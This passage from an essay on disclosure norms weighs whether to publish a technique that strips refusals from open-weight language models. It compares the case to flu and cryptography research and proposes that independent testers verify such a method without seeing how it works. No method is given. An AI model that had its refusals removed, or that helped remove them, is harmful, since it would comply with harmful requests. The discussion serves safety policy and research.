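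Vagueness also harms people whom the findings may not affect. Bitcoin's price fell sharply after the news. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Such reports reassure some users, but each one also helps attackers narrow down where to look.

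A new way to remove refusals is more like the flu research. Developers can't switch to a standard known to resist it, and people building a defence usually need to understand what the attack changes. Withholding the method would therefore slow them as well as people who would misuse it. Delaying publication until there is a fix wouldn't help with models that have already been downloaded, because those can't be repaired.

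Researchers who can remove a language model's refusals could prove that their method works without revealing it. A company could similarly show that it can break a cryptographic system by solving a challenge set by outsiders, without explaining how. The researchers could let an independent tester choose an open-weight model, alter it themselves, and give the tester monitored access to the result. The tester could then confirm how often the altered model complies with harmful requests and how much ability it has lost. Other scientists would know that the method worked on that model, but they would still have to take the explanation of why it works on trust.
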